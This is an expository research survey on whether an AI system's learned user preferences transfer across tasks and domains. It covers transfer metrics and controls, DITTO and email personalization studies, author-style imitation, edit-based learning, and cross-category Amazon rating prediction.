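# Transfer of learned user preferences across tasks and domains

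## What it means for a preference to transfer, and how transfer is measured

Personalization means fitting a system's output to the individual who uses it. An online shop personalizes when it ranks products by a customer's past purchases, and an assistant built on a language model personalizes when it adjusts its answers to what it has stored about its user. Most such systems use preferences in the same task or domain where they learned them, as when a shop uses a customer's book purchases to predict further book purchases. Preference transfer occurs when a system learns a person's preferences in one task or domain, the source setting, and uses them to predict or serve the same person in a different one, the target setting.

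Ruth, an invented office worker, writes short, blunt emails that skip the greeting and rarely explain her answers. An assistant that has a year of these emails would be guessing if it concluded that she wants a plain, cheap laptop, a holiday without fuss and a three-sentence explanation of a diagnosis. People who write tersely at work may want every detail about their own illness, and may spend freely on holiday.

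Ruth's emails may be short because she is busy and on a train, rather than because she prefers brevity. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, measured the replies of two million Yahoo Mail users and found a median length of 20 words from phones and 60 from desktop computers. People also wrote shorter replies to messages that arrived at weekends, and on days when they received more mail.

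### What there is to learn about a person

Ruth's emails could contain evidence of her writing style, her tastes in particular topics, her general tastes and her values. Some of these could plausibly transfer to far more tasks and domains than others.

A user's own writing style, including sentence length, greetings and punctuation, should carry over to other texts that go out in her name. It is weak evidence of what she likes to read and no evidence of what she wants in a laptop. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) notes that research on writing assistants deals mostly with preferences of this kind. Even in writing, the output a user wants can differ from a good imitation of her style. Participants in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026) generally preferred workplace replies that sounded like themselves, but not in every scenario. For a last-minute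 schedule change, for example, the paper suggests that neutral phrasing was sufficient and safer, and one participant described choosing the "corporate thing to do".

A topic-bound taste is a liking for something specific, such as window seats or mechanical keyboards, so it can transfer only to tasks where that subject comes up. *MemoryCD* (2026) tests models on the same people's histories in several product categories. In its tests, a history in electronics helped with home and kitchen goods, while a history in books mostly did not.

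General tastes, such as brevity, thrift or caution, are better candidates for transfer because they make sense without reference to a topic. *Breaking the Information Silo* (2026) argues that recommendation across unlike domains needs such behavioral traits and cannot rely on details about particular items. Whether a given taste is general still needs testing, because Ruth may be thrifty about computers and extravagant about hotels. Tastes can also change one at a time. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) give the example of a user who moves from wanting concise answers to wanting detailed ones but cares about factual accuracy throughout.

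The same doubt applies to how people like to be helped. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes four characters from television comedies by 14 preferences about an assistant's behavior, such as its tone and its freedom to act without asking. In 18 of the 56 combinations of character and preference, the setting differed between work and private life. Because the characters are fictional, this result doesn't show how common such differences are among real people, but the differences are easy to recognize. A system that ignores them risks over-personalization, which means applying a known preference to a request where it does not belong.

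Values could transfer furthest because they give reasons for choices. In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) describe someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products and may therefore prefer natural cleaning supplies. They found that language models did worse on such derived preferences than on the original ones under the same conditions. A value also only partly determines a choice, since concern for the environment might lead Ruth to go on holiday by train or to stay at home.

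### How a system holds what it has learned

The simplest way to store preferences is to keep past examples and copy them into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers. When the history is too long, the system usually retrieves the examples most similar to the current request. This works well within a setting but badly across settings, since a question about laptops doesn't resemble any of Ruth's emails. The model also has to do all the generalizing as it answers.

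A preference summary is a short text, usually written by a language model, that states what a person likes, such as "prefers short answers, dislikes jargon". It generalizes the person's preferences before a new task comes up. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers such descriptions from a user's writing and has a language model grade how closely they match the true preferences, though only for preferences about writing. A user can read a summary, correct it and take it elsewhere. But the summary may omit the context in which a preference holds, for example by recording "prefers short answers" when the user prefers them only in work email.

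Other systems store what they learn as numbers. A user embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, learned for one person to steer the model's output. Per-user weights instead change some of the model's own parameters, or add a small set of new ones, for each person. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains added parameters of this kind and reports how far the win rate drops from the source domains to unseen ones. Its method cut this drop by 47.9%, to 5.98 points. However, the personal information may have stopped helping, or the new domain may be harder for everyone, and the size of the drop does not separate these causes.

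A reward model scores outputs as the person would. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy built one as a small network that takes a vector for the user and a vector for a candidate answer and returns a predicted rating between 0 and 1. The system then chooses among candidates largely by that rating, and the language models that write them stay unchanged. Such a network can transfer only to settings where the candidates have features it can use, so one that scores chatbot answers has no obvious way to take a laptop as input.

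The content of a user's history may deserve attention before its storage format. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same personal histories as plain text and as eight learned vectors. A person's own history beat a similar person's by 2.3 points as text and 3.6 as vectors, and the histories they tried ranked in the same order in both formats. This result comes from one task, on news articles.

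### Retained share and person-specific gain

A transfer test puts the same target questions to a system several times and changes only the history it receives. The no-context baseline is its accuracy when it is told nothing about the person. In-domain accuracy is its accuracy with the person's history from the target setting itself, and cross-domain accuracy is its accuracy with history from other settings only. From these comes the retained share:

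retained share = (cross-domain accuracy − no-context baseline) / (in-domain accuracy − no-context baseline)

A score of 100% means that history from other settings is as useful as history from the target setting. A score of 0% means it is useless, and a negative score means it is misleading. Subtracting the baseline corrects for target settings that are harder for everyone.

The retained share does not reveal whose information did the work. For that a test needs a wrong-person control, the same run with another person's history:

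person-specific gain = cross-domain accuracy with the person's own history − accuracy with a stranger's history

Suppose a system predicts Ruth's laptop choices with 40% accuracy with no context, 60% with her past computer purchases, 50% with only her emails and 47% with only a stranger's emails. The retained share is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 50%, but the person-specific gain is only 3 points. The other 7 points also come with a stranger's emails, perhaps because any office worker's emails contain clues to what office workers buy.

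Real figures exist for nearly all of these measures. In *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning, then had the language model GPT-4o infer whether particular considerations raised or lowered each person's support for a policy. The same arithmetic applies to these beliefs as to purchases. The no-context runs still included demographic details. The retained shares below are calculated from the accuracies that Li and colleagues report.

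| Target topic | Topic of the history in the cross-domain run | No context | In-domain | Cross-domain | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Healthcare | 66.07% | 75.25% | 58.52% | −82% |
| Zoning | Surveillance | 53.49% | 77.62% | 65.41% | 49% |
| Healthcare | Zoning | 55.93% | 71.11% | 51.75% | −28% |
| Average accuracy | | 58.49% | 74.66% | 58.56% | 0.4% |

On average, almost nothing carried over, but results varied widely between pairings. Interviews about surveillance helped a good deal with zoning, while the other two pairings hurt performance. Each topic had only 108 to 126 questions, so part of this variation is probably noise. The retained share also becomes unstable when the in-domain gain is small, as it is for surveillance, so it should be reported with the raw accuracies.

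Li and colleagues also tried a stranger's interview on the target topic, which gave 54.45%. A person's own interview on that topic therefore beat a stranger's by 20.2 points but beat no interview at all by only 16.2. The stranger's answers had pushed the model below its no-context baseline. (Because the stranger talked about the target topic, this run is a control for the in-domain result and does not yield a cross-domain person-specific gain.)

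### Which stranger, and which baseline

Romanova and colleagues show that comparing a person's history with a random stranger's can overstate how much a model gains from knowing the person. In their main task, a model sorts a news article into one of 15 categories, with six earlier articles from the same person's profile as history. Accuracy was 79.4% with the person's own history and 69.2% with a random stranger's. This gap, 10.1 points before rounding, partly reflects subject matter, since a random stranger's articles are also about other subjects. When each person was instead matched to a stranger with the most similar articles, with no stranger used twice, the gap fell to 3.6 points. It fell to 0.9 points with an artificial history, assembled from other people's articles to match both category and content. For people outside the training data, the advantage over a similar stranger was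 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2.

The no-context baseline can also be misleading. When Romanova and colleagues removed the history from a model trained to use one, accuracy fell by 4.8 points. A model trained without histories scored only 2.3 points below the original. The second figure is the fairer estimate of how much the history helped, because the first includes the disruption of removing an input the model had throughout training. With the random stranger's history, accuracy was 7.9 points lower than that of the model trained without histories, so most of the 10.1-point gap was harm from the wrong articles.

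In a transfer test, the user's history should be compared with a stranger's history that comes from the same source setting, is about the same length and covers similar subjects. *Less Is Personal* (2026) applies this idea to individual records, replacing one item in a person's history at a time with a matched item from someone else. It counts a history as personal only if the full history also gives better results than no history. Otherwise, a useless history could look good only because the replacement was harmful.

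A similar control works for judgments of quality. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator with no information about the user preferred the answer written without a user profile in 62.5% of comparisons, compared with 54.8% when the evaluator saw the user's true profile. Using a scrambled profile instead removed 57% of that 7.7-point drop. This supports the paper's interpretation that the match between user and profile matters, but the other 43% of the drop occurred even with a mismatched profile.

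### What most people choose, and how steady one person is

A system can beat its no-context baseline without learning anything about Ruth if it gets better at guessing what people in general want. To account for this, results can also be compared with a population baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common choice, either overall or within the person's demographic group. In the HugAgent data, the most common answer was right 65.77% of the time, compared with 58.49% for GPT-4o without context. Against this baseline, GPT-4o's in-domain gain shrinks from 16.2 points to 8.9. Its cross-domain accuracy, measured when it was given the person's views on another topic, is 7.2 points below the baseline.

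The upper end of the scale is the self-consistency ceiling, the rate at which a person's repeated answers match. Thirteen of Li and colleagues' participants answered again after two weeks and matched their earlier answers 84.84% of the time. Preferences between chatbot answers look less steady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and favored the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

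This ceiling is rough, because both sessions contain noise and a model has to match only one of them. Suppose Ruth chooses between two options and gives her settled preference with probability p each time. Her two sessions then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% implies p = 0.8, so a model that knew all her settled preferences would match 80% of her recorded answers. If she instead always gives the same answer to some questions and picks at random on the rest, the best achievable score is 68%. The real limit probably lies between the two, so a model that scores 65% may be much closer to the limit than to 100%.

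### What a dataset must record

To support these comparisons, a dataset has to record who made each choice, what the options were and in what setting. The rejected options matter because Ruth's purchase of a cheap laptop is evidence of thrift only if she could have bought a more expensive one. Her identity matters because the pooled ratings usually used to train chatbots mix her preferences with everyone else's. PRISM, a set of ratings by 1,500 people of answers from 21 language models, links each rating to the person who gave it, and the same answer can score 85 from one person and 40 from another. To estimate the ceiling, the dataset also has to include some repeated questions, with dates.

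Few datasets do this for one person across several settings. Each company holds only part of a person's data, so the shop that sold Ruth her laptop does not have her email. Privacy limits the data further. Kooti and colleagues could study an exchange only if both correspondents had opted in, and no researcher read the messages. Collecting new data is slow, and many participants drop out or are excluded. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked volunteers for at least four weeks of daily logs, a personal profile and answers to 100 questions across eight areas of life. It enrolled 70 people and kept 42; of the rest, 14 logged too little, 6 left the survey unfinished and 8 failed a final check of the data. Li and colleagues kept 54 of more than 120 participants and spent over $8,350 on payments. *JARVIS-Bench* also defines each participant's answers as the 100% ceiling, so it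 does not measure how much of a model's shortfall comes from participants who would answer differently a month later.

Testing on synthetic users avoids the expense of testing on real ones. Guo and colleagues generated 100 synthetic users with a language model, along with life histories and 1,300 preferences. The same model also generated the link between beauty products and cleaning supplies, so a test on these users can show whether another model draws the same inference, but not whether real shoppers behave that way.

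## Learning from a few emails and testing on other writing tasks

The smallest transfer Ruth's assistant could make is to apply what it learned from her past emails to a new one. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of transfer in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* using DITTO, which adapts a language model to one person from fewer than ten examples. Standard training on human preferences takes thousands of choices between pairs of answers, far more than one person is likely to make.

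### How DITTO works

DITTO learns from demonstrations, which are texts that the person wrote for particular prompts, or edited until they were right. It assumes that the person prefers each demonstration to anything the model would write for the same prompt. The model can therefore supply the losing side of every comparison itself, so a few emails yield a large number of comparisons. The steps are:

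1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations, so that it becomes more likely to write such texts.
2. Have the model write ten new texts for each demonstration's prompt.
3. Form pairs of a preferred and a rejected text. In 70% of pairs, a demonstration beats a text from the current model. In 20%, a demonstration beats a text from an earlier version of the model. In the remaining 10%, a text from a later version beats one from an earlier version.
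4. Train the model on these pairs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the updated model.

Four emails from Ruth would give 40 rejected texts in each round. Step 4 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on comparisons. For a prompt x, a preferred text w and a rejected text l, it minimizes

loss = −log σ(α · log[π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x)] − α · log[π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x)])

Here π is the probability the current model gives to a text, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy saved after step 1. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is a constant. The loss falls when training raises the probability of Ruth's email more than that of the rejected text, both relative to the frozen copy.

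Fine-tuning alone makes the demonstrations more likely, while DITTO also makes the model's usual outputs less likely. Those outputs change during training, so the model has to keep generating new texts to serve as rejected examples. On a benchmark of student writing, the full method won 70.1% of its comparisons. Its win rate fell to 57.3% when Shaikh and colleagues generated all the rejected texts at the start, and to 45.8% when they replaced the frozen copy of the model after every round.

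A pair records only which text is Ruth's, and this limits transfer. Her email may differ from the model's because she dislikes greetings, because the task called for something unusual, or because a human wrote it. Training rewards all these differences alike, but only her dislike of greetings should carry over to her next email on another subject.

### The user study

Shaikh and colleagues recruited 16 people through Twitter, many of them PhD students familiar with prompting language models. Each participant named four email-writing tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback. The researchers chose two at random, and the participant wrote two demonstrations for each, starting from a GPT-4 draft if they wished. The researchers then compared the methods on the other two tasks, which had no demonstrations, so the study tested transfer from some of a person's email tasks to others.

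Five methods each generated one email per test task. Participants chose between the two emails in each of the ten possible pairs, without knowing which method had generated which, and made 320 choices in total.

| Method | Model | What the method had from the participant | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | Four demonstrations | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | Four demonstrations | 55.5% |
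| Few-shot prompting | GPT-4 | Four demonstrations, copied into the prompt | 51.6% |
| Self-written prompt | GPT-4 | Instructions the participant wrote and revised | 46.9% |
| Zero-shot prompting | GPT-4 | Only the task | 27.3% |

Each win rate covers 128 comparisons with the other four methods, so the five rates average 50%. DITTO's lead over every other method was statistically significant. The sample is still small, since each method wrote only 32 emails and a single email could move its method's win rate by up to 3.1 points. (The paper's introduction gives DITTO leads of 23.9 points over few-shot prompting and 27.9 over self-written prompts. The win rates imply 17.2 and 21.9, and they correspond to whole numbers of wins that add up to exactly 320.)

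The two GPT-4 rows are the most useful comparison for transfer because they differ only in whether the model was given four emails written for other tasks. The emails raised the win rate from 27.3% to 51.6%, so something in them was useful beyond the tasks they came from. DITTO's further lead over fine-tuning, with the same model and emails, shows that the training method also matters.

The demonstration and test tasks were similar, however. GPT-4 suggested tasks to participants who wanted ideas, and its instructions specified a single domain and audience and tasks that would lead to "the same style or values". One participant demonstrated an email to a friend about a film, and the test was an email to a friend about a recipe. In Ruth's case, this would be like learning from one terse note to a colleague and writing another, which would not show how she writes to a bereaved neighbor.

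The design also leaves out two of the comparisons that a full transfer test needs. Nobody wrote demonstrations for the test tasks, so there is no in-domain result for calculating the retained share. There was also no wrong-person control, which could have changed the interpretation. When Shaikh and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the two models, stock phrases such as "hope this message finds you well" were characteristic of GPT-4. Four emails from almost anyone might have taught a model to drop these phrases.

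Another experiment in the same paper measured how closely outputs imitated 20 authors, using seven training texts from each. GPT-4 judged which output most resembled something the author had written. DITTO won 77.1% of these comparisons on average. On the more varied of the two text collections, DITTO won 71.7% and GPT-4 with examples won 63.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. These authors never saw the outputs, so the experiment did not measure whether they would have liked them.

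### Other senders' agents as a control

In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) ran the kind of control that DITTO's user study lacks, although only within email. In their method, a large language model first writes an email from a bullet-point summary of what the sender wanted to say. It then compares its attempt with the sender's real email and lists rules that would turn the attempt into the real one. A small model, called a preference agent, learns to predict such rules from the request alone. For a new email, the agent writes the rules and the large model follows them.

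On emails from the energy company Enron, GPT-4o judged the large model's output closer to the real email with the rules than without them in 85.6% of cases. To check whether the agents had learned individual styles, Shashidhar and colleagues trained five agents, each on a different sender's emails, and applied each one to held-out emails from all five senders. Higher scores below mean greater similarity to the real emails.

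| Agent trained on | Rogers's emails | Williams's emails | Perlingiere's emails | Quigley's emails | Nemec's emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers | 0.908 | 0.883 | 0.868 | 0.857 | 0.877 |
| Williams | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.848 |
| Perlingiere | 0.818 | 0.822 | 0.848 | 0.818 | 0.812 |
| Quigley | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.806 | 0.812 | 0.805 |
| Nemec | 0.858 | 0.852 | 0.848 | 0.838 | 0.854 |

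The paper does not label the axes. The rows are probably the agents, since the paper notes that Rogers's agent scored highly on every sender's emails, which fits Rogers's row but not Rogers's column.

On this reading, Rogers's agent matched every other sender's emails better than that sender's own agent did, and Quigley's agent was the worst of the five on Quigley's own emails. If the columns are the agents instead, four senders' own agents matched their emails better than any other agent did, but Rogers's agent still matched Nemec's emails better than Nemec's own agent did (0.858 against 0.854).

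Four of the five agents in the table scored higher on their own sender's emails than on other senders' emails, and Shashidhar and colleagues take this as evidence of personalization. But someone deciding which agent should write Nemec's emails needs to compare the agents' scores on those emails, and Rogers's agent scored highest on them.

Agents scored slightly higher on their own sender's emails, averaging 0.856, than on other people's, where they averaged 0.839. This person-specific gain of 0.017 is the same whether the table's rows or columns represent the agents. Differences in general ability between agents don't explain it, because every agent counts equally in both averages. The gain is small compared with the differences between agents, whose average scores across all five senders range from 0.807 for Quigley's to 0.879 for Rogers's.

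Shashidhar and colleagues attribute this result to Rogers's larger training set and more diverse correspondence, which they say helped his agent learn the underlying task exceptionally well. An agent trained on Rogers's emails can learn how Enron staff wrote, including how long their emails were and how little padding they used, and much of that applies to Nemec too. The 85.6% win rate therefore reflects knowledge of both the sender and the task. A fairer control would give every agent the same amount of training data and use a measure more sensitive to style, since this one mainly captures meaning, most of which the bullet points had already supplied.

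### Imitating everyday authors

Five senders are too few to show how much personal style a model can pick up in general. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation of 400 ordinary authors. A language model received five texts by an author and a summary of a sixth, then wrote its own version of the sixth in the author's style. One automatic check assessed whether the imitation and the real text had the same author. Another ranked all the authors in the collection by how likely they were to have written the imitation, which counted as a success if the real author was in the top five.

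Wang and colleagues also ran four of their six models with the summary but no examples. Averages for those four models, calculated from the published figures, show how much the examples added.

| Genre | Same-author check, no examples | Same-author check, five examples | Author in top five, no examples | Author in top five, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.7% | 96.3% | 85.9% | 89.9% |
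| Email | 85.4% | 96.4% | 28.1% | 59.5% |
| Online forum (Reddit) | 53.2% | 61.3% | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| Blogs | 9.1% | 18.8% | 18.0% | 40.4% |

The 96.4% pass rate for email overstates how well models imitated the sender, because they passed 85.4% of the time without having read any of the sender's writing. The examples made little difference for news, probably because journalists tend to cover distinct subjects and the summary reveals the subject. The ranking is better evidence of personal style, because an imitation that sounds like any office worker won't identify one sender among 150. On this measure, five examples doubled the success rate for email and more than doubled it for blogs. Models therefore did learn something about individual style, even though most blog imitations still failed the same-author check.

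In a follow-up on email, Wang and colleagues replaced the random examples with ones on the same topic as the target text. The right sender then ranked in the top five only 36.0% of the time, down from 69.3%. They suggest that examples from one narrow topic show too little of the range of a person's style. If that is right, a system imitating Ruth should not simply retrieve her most similar emails, and material from her other subjects may help. Results changed little between two and ten examples.

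The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well imitate better. For this report, the study's main limitation is that the examples and the target always came from the same genre, and a better model would not change that. Wang and colleagues did not test transfer between genres because they lacked collections in which the same people write in several genres.

### From one genre to another

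One small collection of that kind exists, with texts by 21 students in six genres, including emails, essays, blog posts and chat. DITTO's benchmarks drew on it, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used it in *PersRM-R1* to test a reward model for personal style. The model reads one text by an author, writes out its reasoning, and then scores two candidate texts by how well each matches the author's style. Its training examples came from news articles, emails and essays. The correct candidate was either another text by the same author or a lightly reworded one, and the wrong candidate came from a different author or a language model.

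The cross-domain test consisted of 439 pairs based on three authors and three genres (blog posts, interview transcripts and chat logs) that were not in the training set. The larger version of PersRM-R1, with 7 billion parameters, chose correctly in 92.3% of pairs, compared with 94.6% on new authors from the same collection in familiar genres. Its base model scored 72.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Llama 3.1 70B, a general model ten times the size with no special training, scored slightly higher than PersRM-R1, at 93.7%.

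Three reward models trained on general preferences scored only 62.8% to 68.8%, which suggests that what people like in general is a poor guide to how one person writes.

The skill of judging style transferred to genres that were new to the judge, but *PersRM-R1* does not specify whether the author's sample and the candidates came from different genres. If the judge compared blog posts with blog posts, the result does not show whether Ruth's emails would help it recognize her blog. *HyperStyler* (2026) has a similar result for a system that rewrites text in an author's style. Trained only on news, it performed almost as well on blogs as an earlier system trained on blogs. The method generalized, but the experiment did not test transferring one person's style from news to blogs.

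### Learning from edits, with real and simulated users

Edits are a more direct sign of what a person wants, because someone who changes a draft has rejected part of it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) builds a framework called PRELUDE around this idea. An assistant drafts a text, such as an email or an article summary, and the user corrects it. The assistant infers a preference from the correction and applies it to later drafts to reduce further editing. The paper's algorithm, CIPHER, beat the alternatives on two tasks, but GPT-4 played the user, and the researchers left tests with people to future work.

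In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version with both human and LLM-simulated users. The assistant summarized a series of Wikipedia articles, and the user revised each summary for a fixed audience, such as busy managers or young children watching television. Because every article had a new subject, the assistant had to apply the style across topics. One version of the assistant saw the last five pairs of drafts and revisions, another kept a running list of inferred preferences, and a third did not learn from the revisions.

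With GPT-4o as the simulated user, both learning versions beat the version without learning after a single edit, then stopped improving for the remaining 19 articles. With human users, the version that saw past revisions showed no significant improvement over ten articles. The version with the running list improved, but Gröner and Chiou distrust that result because all eight people in that group seemed to have simply cut sentences from the drafts, and longer loading times may have driven away more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou conclude that learning brought the human users no benefit.

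The human experiment is weak evidence. Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people and kept 30. The 46 they excluded included 18 who finished in under five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged. The researchers measured success by how closely the draft resembled the participant's revision, so a draft could score well because it was good or because the participant put little effort into editing. Participants' ratings of the drafts correlated with this measure at only 0.37. The assistants also lacked CIPHER's step of retrieving similar past cases, so the study does not refute CIPHER.

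There is reason to doubt results from simulated users alone. In the versions for children, GPT-4o's revisions averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words), while people's averaged 88. The simulated style was also more extreme and more consistent, which makes it easier to infer. GPT-4o also played the assistant, so the drafts and the revisions both reflected what one model had learned about writing for children. People's edits are affected by fatigue, haste and a willingness to settle for a passable draft, and an assistant can wrongly infer preferences from any of these.

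The task also falls short of testing personal preference, because the researchers assigned the audiences. A participant who revised for children was not showing how they themselves like to read or write. Even a clear success would have shown only that an assigned style transfers from one topic to another. DITTO's user study comes closer to testing personal preference, since its participants chose their own tasks and judged emails written as if by them.

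### Beyond writing

All of these experiments tested transfer to other texts. The only result from outside ordinary prose is a side effect of DITTO. Models trained on a person's demonstrations often refused to write computer programs, with replies such as "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues avoided the problem by switching off the personal parameters for such requests. The refusals show that training on one kind of task can harm performance on another, but they are not evidence about anyone's programming preferences.

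None of these collections links a writer's texts to choices such as which laptop to buy or which holiday to book. DITTO's results support using a person's emails to draft similar emails, but they are not evidence that an assistant can infer thrift or caution from those emails.

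## Learning from product reviews and predicting choices in another product category

Unlike the email collections, online shop records show one person's choices in several settings. If someone reviews novels, headphones and saucepans under one account, researchers can hide the saucepan ratings and try to predict them from the other reviews. *MemoryCD*, a benchmark from March 2026, does this with reviews from real Amazon customers.

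### How MemoryCD works

Each record contains a product and its description, a rating from one to five stars, a date, and the title and text of the shopper's review. For the cross-domain test, the researchers selected 323 people who were active in all four product categories (Books, Electronics, Personal Care, and Home & Kitchen). These people were unusually prolific, averaging 973 reviews each.

Home & Kitchen is the target setting. For each person's three most recent products there, a language model has to:

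1. predict the star rating;
2. rank a set of candidate products by how much the person would want them;
3. write a title for the person's review, given its text;
4. write the whole review.

The two writing tasks measure word overlap with the shopper's own text, so they partly test imitation. The two decision tasks come closer to testing preferences.

The models receive no training on these shoppers, and their only information about them is the history in the prompt. The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro with no history, with the shopper's history from one other category, and with their history from all three. The simplest method copies the whole history into the prompt, which can take up to 387,000 tokens. Five other methods store or condense the history and pass on only part of it.

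*MemoryCD* scores rating predictions by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between predicted and actual ratings:

MAE = (1/n) · Σ |predicted rating − actual rating|

If a model predicts 5, 4 and 3 stars and the shopper gives 5, 5 and 1, the errors are 0, 1 and 2, so the mean absolute error (MAE) is 1 star. A lower MAE is better, but zero is not achievable because, as *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) notes, people who rate the same item twice are measurably inconsistent.

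### What carried over to Home & Kitchen

Electronics was the most useful source. It cut GPT-5's error by 0.13 stars and Claude's by about 0.35.

| Model | No history | Electronics history | History from all three other categories | Home & Kitchen history (different shoppers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.354 | 0.261 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.570 | 0.330 |

Electronics review history appeared to preserve 77% of GPT-5's in-domain gain and 61% of Claude's. These percentages are only indicative because the last column comes from a separate group of 110 people, each with more than 500 Home & Kitchen reviews.

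With Books history, the models scored about the same on many measures as with no history. Both models in the table had a larger error with history pooled from the three categories than with Electronics history alone. However, GPT-5 ranked products best with the pooled history, and much better than with no history.

Even so, ranking stayed far below its in-domain level. *MemoryCD* scores ranking from 0 to 1 by how high the right products appear within the top three places. With pooled history, GPT-5 scored 0.299, compared with 0.610 for the other group of shoppers with Home & Kitchen history. Gemini scored 0.255 and 0.444. The volume of irrelevant material was part of the problem. Retrieving only the records most relevant to the request raised GPT-5's pooled-history score to 0.355 and Gemini's to 0.349.

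### Shared attributes or rating habits

*MemoryCD* explains the success of Electronics by product attributes that matter in both categories, such as brand, durability and functionality. This is plausible. If Ruth complains that her headphones broke within a month, she will probably care whether a kettle lasts, which would be hard to predict from her opinions of novels.

But Ruth's Electronics history also shows how generously she rates. If she gives three stars to products that most people give five, a model can reduce its error by predicting lower ratings for her, without learning what she likes.

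Some of the gain might appear even if the model were given another shopper's history. An error of 0.9 is very large for Amazon ratings, which tend to cluster at five stars. A model that guesses four for someone who always gives five is wrong by a full star every time, and almost any shopper's history would correct this. *MemoryCD* does not report results using another shopper's history or the error from predicting each shopper's average rating, so its figures cannot separate these explanations.

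The weak result for Books is some evidence that rating habits are not the whole explanation. If Ruth were equally strict about everything, her book ratings would show it just as clearly as her electronics ratings do. Rating habits could still be the whole explanation only if people are strict about some categories and lenient about others. This is possible, since someone may rate a novel by how much it moved her and a blender by whether it works.

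*Breaking the Information Silo* offers some evidence against the idea that transfer depends on shared attributes. It tested every pairing of Amazon Books, the book site Goodreads and the video game shop Steam. Transfer between games and books was not systematically worse than transfer between the two book sites, and the gains depended more on how much data the target site had. However, the source and target users were different people. The system found people on the source site who resembled the target user and drew on their data as a group, so the result doesn't show how well one person's tastes in one category predict their choices in another.

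### How far averages go

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Preferences in Personalized Recommendation?*, showed that much of the accuracy in predicting ratings requires no knowledge of taste. They compared three published methods based on language models with two simple averages on 1,000 Amazon ratings of books, clothing, kitchen goods and electronics. The averages were the mean of the shopper's past ratings and the mean of everyone's ratings of the product. They matched or beat the personalized methods on both MAE and a related measure that penalizes large errors more heavily.

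Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, found the same weakness in a different test. They gave eight language models five of a person's past reviews and asked them to predict that person's rating of a sixth item. On Amazon books and on recipes, the models predicted less accurately than the average of the person's five past ratings. Most ratings in both datasets were at or near the maximum, so always guessing a high rating would work well.

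Ryu and Yanaka's results on films are more encouraging. They compared prompts containing only a person's past scores with prompts that also contained the text of the reviews. Both versions show how generously the person rates, so any improvement must come from the text. With OpenAI's o3, adding the text reduced the error measure by 13.0% and raised the correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.147.

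The review text also improved the correlation for all eight models in the half of cases where the past films' plots were less similar to the new film's. Some models did better with reviews of dissimilar films than with bare scores for similar ones. Reviews apparently give reasons that apply to other films, although they may also show how the writer uses the scale ("I never give a ten"). The same comparison would be easy to run across product categories by giving a model Ruth's electronics ratings with and without her comments.

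### Comparing people instead of predicting stars

Tan and colleagues built a benchmark, PerRecBench, to remove the advantage of averages. It asks which of several people liked the same product most, relative to how they usually rate:

relative rating = rating of this product − the person's average rating

Everyone in a group bought the product within a short period, so differences in product quality cannot explain the order. Each person had rated more than 20 products beforehand, and the relative ratings of any two people in a group differed by more than 0.6.

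Suppose Ruth's ratings average 2.6 stars and Omar's average 4.8. They buy the same kettle, and Ruth gives it 3 stars while Omar gives it 4. Omar's rating is higher, but Ruth is more pleased than usual and Omar is disappointed. Now suppose model A predicts that each person will give their average rating, while model B correctly predicts that the kettle suits Ruth better than Omar but is wrong about how they use the stars.

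| | Ruth | Omar | MAE | Who liked it more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rating | 3 (relative +0.4) | 4 (relative −0.8) | | Ruth |
| Model A | 2.6 (relative 0) | 4.8 (relative 0) | 0.6 | Tie |
| Model B | 5 (relative +2.4) | 3 (relative −1.8) | 1.5 | Ruth |

Model A's predictions have the smaller error but do not distinguish the users who liked the kettle from those who did not. Model B ranks the users correctly, even though its error is more than twice as large.

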